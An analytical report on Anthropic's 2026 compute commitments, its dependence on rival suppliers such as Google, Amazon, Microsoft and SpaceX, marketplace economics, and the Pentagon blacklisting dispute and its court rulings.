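Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, a competitor, could take away a large part of Anthropic's computing. SpaceX's capacity will cost $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as all the computing Anthropic used in the third quarter ($9.9 billion). Google and Amazon can't easily withdraw their capacity, since they too have signed long contracts, although the published terms include much more detail about Anthropic's right to leave than about theirs.

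The SpaceX leases may also explain much of the short-term spending. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus lists an agreement with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion in a full quarter. If Anthropic counts this as short-term computing, much of the extra cost paid for the right to end the agreement.

### What the fixed payments do to Anthropic's choices

Critics read the contracts as committing Anthropic to growth. Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and in June it had about $10.8 billion of signed future sales, around 1 percent of what it has committed to suppliers. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which passes some of its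 risk on to them.

The payments also give Anthropic a financial reason to keep its chips running. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. (Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research is larger than that whole bill, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.) With this much research to do, Anthropic will rarely leave chips idle, even if customers leave. It has already paid for the chips, so another training run costs it little more than staff time, while holding back means paying for computing it doesn't use. This incentive is unwelcome because Anthropic may need to delay training for safety reasons, as it did in November 2026.

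Anthropic's defenders can answer that it would be worse off without the contracts. It was already short of computing power in the spring, and chips it doesn't reserve may go to OpenAI. When Anthropic announced its April deal with Google and Broadcom, it described its buying as a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" to keep up with its customers.

Past results mostly support this defense. Zinner calculates that computing cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55 percent of its revenue a year later. According to the prospectus, this happened because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had reserved in advance. If it had reserved less, it would have had to turn customers away or buy more capacity at short-term prices. Tully found that Anthropic also generated about $3.45 billion in free cash flow in the first half of 2026,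 so it was not relying on investors' money.

In the third quarter, computing costs rose 77 percent and revenue rose 47 percent, which pushed computing back up to 58 percent of revenue. If that share held, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue, three times its third-quarter rate, to support the $117 billion a year it owes on average in the late 2020s. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so tripling it within a few years is quite possible, though ambitious.

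Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic prepares for slower growth. At a conference in December 2025, he said buying too little computing power would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic therefore plans around roughly the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten.

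This is a sensible rule, but it depends on the forecast. Amodei also described it before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts, including the ones with Amazon and SpaceX. A one-in-ten chance of doing worse than planned matters for a company that says its technology could be catastrophic if mishandled, because careful decisions about it would be harder to make in financial trouble.

The defenders' reading seems right for the next year or two, while Anthropic has more than three times the coming year's payments in reserve. After that, the critics' reading becomes more plausible, because the payments will be much larger by 2028. If Anthropic has stopped growing by then, its reserves will shrink by tens of billions of dollars a year.

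### Whether a single supplier would have demanded less

Anthropic would probably owe large fixed payments even if it had only one supplier. Somebody has to pay for data centers and chips years before they earn anything. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that lenders will finance the equipment because a long lease gives them predictable payments. Lenders worry more about Anthropic than about an older company because Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly but has no long record of stability. Those concerns would be at least as strong if all the money came through one cloud company.

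The contracts support the same conclusion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each insisted on a minimum commitment that Anthropic can't cancel, though each is rich enough to build data centers without a customer's guarantee. OpenAI's $250 billion order from Microsoft, its former exclusive supplier, is also larger than Anthropic's commitment to any one partner in the September draft.

Anthropic might have owed less for unused capacity with a single supplier. It has to meet each company's minimum separately, and spending more with one does not reduce what it owes another. Suppose Anthropic needed $36 billion of cloud computing in a year, slightly more than its three minimums combined, but the work best suited Google's chips. It might buy $22 billion from Google, $8 billion from Amazon and $6 billion from Microsoft. If the contracts settled up every year, it would then owe Amazon another $3 billion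 and Microsoft $0.7 billion. With one supplier and one minimum of $34 billion, it would owe nothing extra.

That $3.7 billion is a cost of diversification, about 10 percent of the bill in this example. Anthropic can reduce it by sending more work to suppliers whose commitments it is behind on, which its software for moving work between clouds should make easier. But it would then be choosing chips to satisfy its contracts rather than choosing the best chip for each job, which was the point of having several kinds.

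Diversification has probably added more to the total by making such large orders possible. No single supplier could easily have provided all this capacity in the time Anthropic wanted it. OpenAI's orders grew enormously once it could buy from suppliers other than Microsoft, and Anthropic's have grown similarly. With only Amazon to buy from, Anthropic would likely owe less because it would have less computing, and it would have lost customers to rivals that had more. Its many contracts do add up to a heavy obligation, as critics say, but most of that comes from how fast Anthropic chose to grow.

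Having many suppliers could hurt Anthropic most if it needed more time to pay. Each supplier would want the others to wait first, so reaching an agreement could be slow and difficult. A single supplier could agree to a delay in one negotiation, and would have good reason to keep its only large AI customer in business. It could also ask for something in return, perhaps a veto like the one Microsoft held over OpenAI.

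## Buying from competitors: Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all supply Anthropic with computing power and compete with it. Their contracts set how much Anthropic pays but leave the suppliers some choice about how well they treat it. There is no publicly documented case of any of the four taking computing power from Anthropic to help its own models. SpaceX could do this most easily, because from early 2027 it can end its contracts on 90 days' notice. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also publicly claimed a right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

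### Selling Claude through the clouds

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as quoted by EconoTimes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Their role as distributors has grown very quickly. When a business buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company bills the customer and passes the money on to Anthropic, minus its fee.

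The table combines marketplace shares from EconoTimes with revenue figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and adds the third quarter of 2026.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through marketplaces | Amount through marketplaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion |
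| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 44% | $14.6 billion |

The share has fallen slightly since 2025, but the amount in nine months of 2026 was almost seven times the total for 2025.

龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting on the September draft, puts the marketplace fees at about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents of each dollar customers spent through the marketplaces. At that rate, Anthropic would have paid about $2.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told its own investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. If Anthropic counted only what it keeps, the marketplaces would account for about 40 percent of its revenue instead of 44 percent.

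In return, Anthropic gets customers it would struggle to reach alone. A large company that already has a contract with Amazon can start using Claude without approving a new vendor. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, these customers could still buy it from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, but some would choose another model on Amazon's marketplace because that would be easier. Selling through three marketplaces limits this loss, provided Anthropic still has the chips to serve the customers who move.

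### How a cloud company could favor its own models

During a shortage, a cloud company could harm Anthropic most by keeping the best chips for itself. Google has promised Anthropic a large amount of capacity, so Google is mainly free to decide who gets the chips beyond that amount and who gets the newest ones first.

The evidence about Google mostly suggests the opposite. Current and former employees said in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that researchers sometimes felt they were losing computing power to paying customers. Some left, including Ioannis Antonoglou, a longtime contributor to Google's AI lab, DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*.

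But the employees also said that Google's computing power went mostly to high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini. The researchers who went without it were therefore mostly not working on Gemini, Claude's main competitor at Google. Their complaints show that Google will put customers ahead of some of its own research, but not that it would put Anthropic ahead of Gemini.

Google's cloud division and its AI lab also have different interests. Thomas Kurian, who runs the cloud division, has said that selling computing power to Anthropic follows naturally from Google being a "platform company". The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks he probably won an internal fight for more control over how Google allocates its computing power. That is good for Anthropic, but Google's management could reverse the decision if it became worried about Gemini.

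Microsoft is harder to assess. In July 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, although Microsoft had doubled its capacity in two years. Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that the company did not say how it divided this capacity between its own products and its largest customers. Paid business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant, which also needs computing power, had grown from 20 million to 30 million. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic waits longer as a result.

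A cloud company could also raise its marketplace fee. If the average fee had been 25 cents on the dollar instead of 16, Anthropic would have paid about $1.3 billion more in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could respond to an increase by encouraging customers to buy directly or through another cloud. The 16 cents is an average for 2025, so it doesn't show whether any one company charges more than the others or has raised its fee since.

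Favoritism in product placement would be harder to detect, because a marketplace has to list models in some order and its owner's salespeople have to recommend something. Anthropic warned in the September draft that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this might influence how they allocate computing power and promote its products. If Amazon knew that a customer was paying $10 million a year for Claude, it could offer its own model for $8 million. 龙's summary of the warning includes no example of a cloud company using the information this way, though doing so would look much like ordinary selling.

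Cloud companies may also benefit from learning about new Claude models early. To sell a model on the day it comes out, they presumably have to prepare their servers beforehand, so some of their staff know roughly when it is coming and what hardware it needs. Google could use this information to time a Gemini release. US Federal Trade Commission staff found that cloud companies receive confidential information from AI developers.

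Amazon and Google also collect payments from some of Anthropic's customers and hold the money for a time. At the end of 2025 they were collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42 percent a year earlier. A payment dispute could have hurt Anthropic when it was smaller, but it now has more than $130 billion in reserve. It could easily manage a three-month delay in all marketplace payments, which would hold up about $7.5 billion at the third-quarter rate.

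### The shortage of 2026 and the SpaceX deal

Anthropic grew much faster than its supply of computing power in early 2026. In April it said its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei described "80x growth per year in revenue and usage" for the first quarter, and calls the result "a severe compute deficit".

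Anthropic needed a supplier whose chips were already running, because the capacity from its new contract with Google and Broadcom would not begin to arrive until 2027.

SpaceX had such chips at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis it had built up for Grok, the model from its AI business, xAI. It had since moved Grok's training to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips. Axios adds that SpaceX wanted revenue before it listed its shares in June, and that the deal let Musk annoy his main adversary, Sam Altman of OpenAI.

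In May Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal soon included part of Colossus 2 and kept growing. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies described the deal to investors. The September figure comes from the draft of Anthropic's prospectus.

| Document | Price per month | Total if it runs to the end | Earliest end if either side gives notice |
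| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | $44 billion to $46 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft, September 2026 | – | Up to $84.5 billion | – |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything | Up to $120.5 billion | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |

The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs, which works out to roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. The market rent for Nvidia's H200, an older chip, was $6.53 in late November. The comparison is rough because the Colossus sites contain a mix of chips and rents changed over the summer, but SpaceX does not seem to have charged an extortionate price.

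The deal also hurt Anthropic's reputation. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison points out that the gas turbines powering Colossus at first ran without clean-air permits or pollution controls. He also reports that the night before the announcement, xAI gave some of its customers two weeks' notice that it was retiring several Grok models, including one released only the previous November. Willison wonders whether those models were running on Colossus 1. If they were, xAI dropped smaller customers to make room for Anthropic, and it might one day drop Anthropic for someone else.

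### Whether Musk can take the chips back

Musk claimed a right to withdraw the capacity over Anthropic's conduct. In May he wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, but that "we reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

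It is much less certain that the contract includes this condition. The press release did not mention it, and neither Fortune (2026) nor Euronews (2026) could establish whether the agreement did. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings allow either side to cancel on notice and do not mention Anthropic's conduct. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it did not have to publish the agreements themselves, so a separate clause could exist. But if SpaceX could remove a large part of Anthropic's computing overnight, Anthropic would presumably have had to warn the people buying its shares.

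After the first few months, SpaceX hardly needs a conduct clause because it can cancel for any reason, including Musk's opinion of Claude. It told the regulator that either company could cancel "without adverse contractual consequences". A conduct clause would matter mainly during the periods in which neither side can give notice, which end in January and March 2027. It could also matter if it let SpaceX withdraw immediately, which could cut off customers the same day. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could move much of its work elsewhere.

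SpaceX wanted to be able to leave early. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's", Musk wrote in a post that Gizmodo quotes, describing the deal as a 180-day lease. But the terms are not special to Anthropic. Google, which rents chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, can also end its contract on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Judging by SpaceX's usual terms, SpaceX can end that contract on the same notice. It therefore probably asked for the clause to keep its commercial options open rather than to control Anthropic.

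Musk has also become friendlier. By July he said he had been wrong about Anthropic, though he still described it as a rival, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. This makes a hostile cancellation less likely for now. But Musk went from calling Anthropic evil to doing business with it in only three months, and he could change his mind again.

The lease might also make Anthropic more careful about what it says. Euronews reports that in early 2026 Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, and regulators on several continents opened investigations. A company devoted to AI safety might reasonably want to criticize a competitor for this, but since May Anthropic has had a financial reason not to. There is no evidence that it has held back, though self-censorship would be hard to detect.

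### Firm and cancellable contracts

Anthropic's long contracts with Google and Amazon also oblige those companies to supply it. If Google wanted Anthropic's TPUs for Gemini, it would have to break its contract. Anthropic could sue, but winning damages two years later would not replace the chips. SpaceX could end its contract with 90 days' written notice.

Anthropic can leave SpaceX just as easily, but the value of that right depends on the market. In June, SpaceX told the regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers for the chips because of the shortage. Anthropic badly needed computing power at that point, so it had much more to lose from a cancellation.

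The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of computing power by late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX cut the rent for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, about what its big customers already paid.

Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX began offering them to new tenants for about $5 an hour each. At that price, they would bring in about $180 million a month, or around 6 percent of Anthropic's full monthly bill from SpaceX. The reduction is small, but it shows that Anthropic can give back computing power it no longer wants. It could not reduce its minimum payments to Google or Amazon this way.

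SpaceX may still have another customer for the chips Anthropic leases. According to Kowalski, Musk said in November that Google wanted more of SpaceX's computing power. If SpaceX canceled Anthropic's lease, it might rent the chips to Google, which is Anthropic's competitor, supplier and shareholder. Rents were falling and Musk had an interest in making demand for his chips sound strong, so his remark is weak evidence that Google would take all of them.

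The main danger for Anthropic is losing SpaceX's capacity before replacements arrive. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the capacity under both agreements by the end of May 2027. Much of what it has ordered elsewhere will arrive later or depends on other companies. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier obtaining financing. For example, most of Lambda's contract ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027.

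Losing SpaceX as a supplier in the spring of 2027 would therefore hurt Anthropic, even if chips were becoming cheaper. Anthropic would be trying to replace capacity that costs $3.1 billion a month, and such a large order would push up rents.

It makes sense for Anthropic to use firm contracts for computing power it can't do without and cancellable ones for temporary needs, and it seems to be moving in that direction. It says it will replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open, and Cape Fear Advisors assumes that the SpaceX leases would end first.

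### How far shared profit restrains a competitor

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that the suppliers make money when Anthropic succeeds. Rijo reports that in one quarter during the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business. Most of that income was a gain on paper, but Amazon would lose some of it by damaging Claude's sales.

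SpaceX has even more at stake relative to its size. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was earning more than half its money from those rentals. Meanwhile, Musk was sidelining some of his own AI projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine. This is the strongest evidence for the defenders' view, because a competitor cut back its own products while renting chips to rivals.

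A rough example shows how much protection shared profit might give. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's marketplace, and serving that customer costs $40 whichever model the customer uses.

- If the customer uses Claude, Amazon gets a $16 fee. Anthropic is left with $44 after its costs, and Amazon's stake of about 15 percent entitles it to the equivalent of $6.60 of that. Amazon's total is about $23.
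- If the customer uses Amazon's own model, Amazon keeps the full $60.

Anthropic owes Amazon the same minimum for computing power in both cases, so those payments don't affect the comparison. (They also mean that a supplier with a firm contract loses less when Anthropic does badly, as long as Anthropic can still pay.)

Shared profit gives Amazon a reason not to sabotage Claude. If Amazon made Claude worse, perhaps by giving it slower chips, it would come out ahead only if more than about 38 percent of the customers who left moved to Amazon's own model instead of going to another company. If it had no stake in Anthropic and charged no fee, it would gain from every customer who moved to its model and lose nothing from the others.

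Sharing in Anthropic's profits gives Amazon a reason not to drive Claude's customers away, but much less reason to hold back from promoting its own model. If a salesperson recommends that model and the customer stays with Claude anyway, Amazon still gets its $23. A supplier in this position might therefore try to win those customers for itself.

The restraint is probably weaker for Google. It owns about as much of Anthropic as Amazon does, but Gemini is one of Claude's strongest competitors, so more of the customers who left Claude would choose Google's model. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and could gain if customers switched to OpenAI's models. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic and does not sell Claude, so its only restraint is the rent Anthropic pays. That rent matters most when SpaceX would struggle to find another tenant, so the falling prices in November made Anthropic somewhat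 safer.

Microsoft stood to profit greatly from OpenAI's success, yet OpenAI still ran short of servers. Profit gives a supplier a reason to help, but the supplier may need its chips for other uses or have none to spare.

Shared profit also gives Amazon more reason to protect Anthropic's sales than to protect Anthropic's freedom to make unprofitable decisions. If Anthropic held back a promising model because it seemed unsafe, Amazon would lose marketplace fees and its Anthropic shares might fall in value. The financial interest that discourages Amazon from harming Claude would then give it a reason to press for the model's release.

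## The 2026 Pentagon dispute: whether pressure can reach every supplier at once

Having several suppliers protects Anthropic only if they don't all fail it at the same time. The US government came close to making them all fail in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest AI customers. They never had to choose, because the ban had no basis in law and a judge blocked it after four weeks. In June the Commerce Department used export controls instead, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, regardless of whose chips they ran on.

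### Suppliers that fail together

A rough calculation shows how much a shared risk matters. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of cutting Anthropic off in a given year for reasons of its own, and there is also a 1 percent chance that the government makes all of them do it. (Both numbers are invented.) With n suppliers, the chance of losing every one of them is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ.

| Number of suppliers | Chance of losing all, without the shared risk | Chance of losing all, with it |
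| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |

The second supplier removes most of the danger. The third and fourth add almost nothing, because what remains is nearly all shared risk.

Anthropic's suppliers share one such risk, since they all depend on TSMC's factories. The US government is another, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main cloud suppliers in February 2026, all sell to the military, and Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its best chips.

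### From contract talks to a blacklist

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of what is known about the dispute that followed comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested.

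Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

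Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits partly on technical grounds. In emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating for the Pentagon, he wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

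Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

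Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Losing the contract was affordable: $100 million a year was about 2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

In a Truth Social post more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

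The negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here".

### What officials announced and what the law covered

Hegseth's ban covered much more than using Claude, because it applied to commercial activity, which includes renting servers to Anthropic and buying its shares. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reported that day that the label would force anyone seeking military business to cut ties with the company. On that reading, Amazon would have had to drop Anthropic, the customer for which it had built its Indiana campus, to keep its Pentagon contracts.

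The law Hegseth relied on, section 3252, is much narrower. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier's products out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or commanding troops. The secretary must find a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. The law doesn't let him bar a company from other agencies or stop contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

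The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| Government action | What it restricted | Could it cut off Anthropic's computing? | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's products by federal agencies | No | Ruled unlawful in California |
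| Hegseth's post, February 27 | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Yes, if enforced as written | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Section 3252 designation, March | Anthropic's products in national security systems | No | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Supply Chain Security Act designation, March | Claude in covered Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | No | Upheld on appeal; rehearing requested |

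Amodei read the formal notice narrowly from the start. According to Fortune (2026), he said it applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized Hegseth's wider ban, and did not try to defend it.

But the suppliers couldn't ignore the ban in early March. Hegseth had not withdrawn it, and a government lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against it, telling Lin that the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors. The Pentagon could therefore have enforced the ban without legal authority by quietly denying new work to companies that disobeyed, and a supplier punished this way would have struggled to prove it.

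### How the suppliers responded

Microsoft's lawyers concluded within days that the company could keep selling Claude, including through GitHub, its service for software developers, to every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon issued similar statements, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. All three companies therefore gave up some business to comply with the designation, but none treated Hegseth's broader ban as binding.

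On March 10, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft also went to court, asking Lin to let it file a brief supporting a temporary block on the designation (Microsoft, 2026). It described itself as a major government contractor that had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the military. The Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude but had given its contractors none. Microsoft warned that contractors would have to search their products for Claude immediately, rebuild some of them and perhaps renegotiate their contracts.

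Microsoft was thus defending its own products as well as Anthropic. It was a more dependable ally because it would have lost money if Anthropic lost the case. GeekWire saw the brief as a sign of deepening ties between the companies and of Microsoft's willingness to challenge the government at important moments.

Microsoft's support had limits. It asked only for a pause for Anthropic and the Pentagon to negotiate, and it noted that other companies had recently agreed on terms with the Pentagon, citing as an example OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns. Microsoft agreed with Anthropic about domestic mass surveillance but took a narrower position on weapons. It opposed using AI to "start a war without human control", which would not rule out autonomous weapons in a war that people had started.

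Amazon and Google were quieter. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces the appeals docket through late August. That docket lists no brief from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, though it does list one from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Unlike the cloud companies, Nvidia does not sell Claude, so it had no service to continue or withdraw.

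Four technology trade groups filed a brief in the appeals case (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), and two of the lawyers named on it had also worked on Microsoft's brief. Trade groups let companies oppose the government without putting their own names on a brief, so Amazon and Google may have helped Anthropic more than the docket shows.

The suppliers' later actions are probably better evidence than their statements. In April, Amazon and Google greatly expanded their deals with Anthropic, and in May SpaceX, which launches satellites for the military, began leasing computing power to Anthropic. One of the two designations was in force throughout. The companies probably would not have tied so much money to Anthropic if they had expected the Pentagon to punish them for working with it.

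One weakness in this evidence is that Lin had blocked Hegseth's ban on March 26, before any of those deals, and the remaining designation did not restrict selling computing power to Anthropic. The suppliers kept working with Anthropic during the four weeks before her order, but they might have behaved differently if the ban had lasted a year.

### The two court cases

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level was rising because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

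The memo also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. After Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government backed away from the memo's claim and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic to keep hidden changes out of future models. Lin replied that a vendor does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms or asking difficult questions.

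Anthropic did worse in the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the second law. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The United States was fighting a war at the time, and the judges weighed the military's needs against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". MeriTalk noted that the designation still barred contractors from using Claude on defense contracts.

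The same court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

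Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they differ on how far judges should defer to the Pentagon. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

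The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because that court has reversed three major rulings favoring the executive branch since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Even if Anthropic loses, the September ruling covers Claude's use in military work and does not stop anyone from selling chips to Anthropic.

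Briefs from Anthropic's allies had some effect in California. Lin quoted one from trade associations representing government contractors as evidence of canceled contracts and frozen partnerships. She also relied on one from 38 employees of major AI companies to show that the government's actions discouraged people from speaking. Neither brief decided the case, since the main evidence of the government's motive was its statements.

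### Customers were easier to scare than suppliers

The dispute did more harm to Anthropic's sales than to its supply of computing power. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the restrictions took effect.

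A customer can replace Claude much more easily than Amazon can replace Anthropic. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single provider of language models. Like Anthropic, Lockheed had diversified its suppliers, so it could drop Anthropic more easily.

Some customers may also avoid Claude where the law allows it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that military contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor with thousands of programmers might find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that none of them had used it on a Pentagon project. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational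 harm" whatever the outcome in court. Anthropic also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic's revenue still grew very quickly in 2026, so the company could evidently absorb the loss. That would have been harder in a slump, when Anthropic would need revenue from every customer to make its fixed payments.

At least one investor also yielded to the pressure. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic could easily raise that sum elsewhere.

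### Powerful allies with a common weakness

Google and SpaceX kept supplying Anthropic even though the government's position gave them a good excuse to abandon a competitor. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon later added ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok. If Claude had disappeared, Google and SpaceX could have competed for its military and commercial customers.

Having several suppliers probably helped Anthropic withstand this kind of informal pressure. If Google had dropped Anthropic to please the Pentagon, Amazon and Microsoft could have taken over Anthropic's business. The government would have had to persuade all three, and each had reason to wait to see what the others did. A sole supplier could have given in without worrying that a rival would gain.

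The government also needed Anthropic. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model would help defend important software against hackers, and senior White House officials held talks with Amodei that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. A complete ban on doing business with Anthropic would also have deprived these agencies of the model, because Anthropic could not have run it for long without its cloud suppliers.

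The suppliers' dependence on federal business could still matter in a later dispute. Microsoft warned in its brief that if a designation can disrupt one part of a product, companies will "change the way they approach" their business relationships. A supplier might, for example, ask for the right to end its contract if the government acts against Anthropic, or ask Amodei to keep his next disagreement with the Pentagon private. The deals of April and May suggest that suppliers had not made such demands on a large scale, but the published terms are too incomplete to rule this out.

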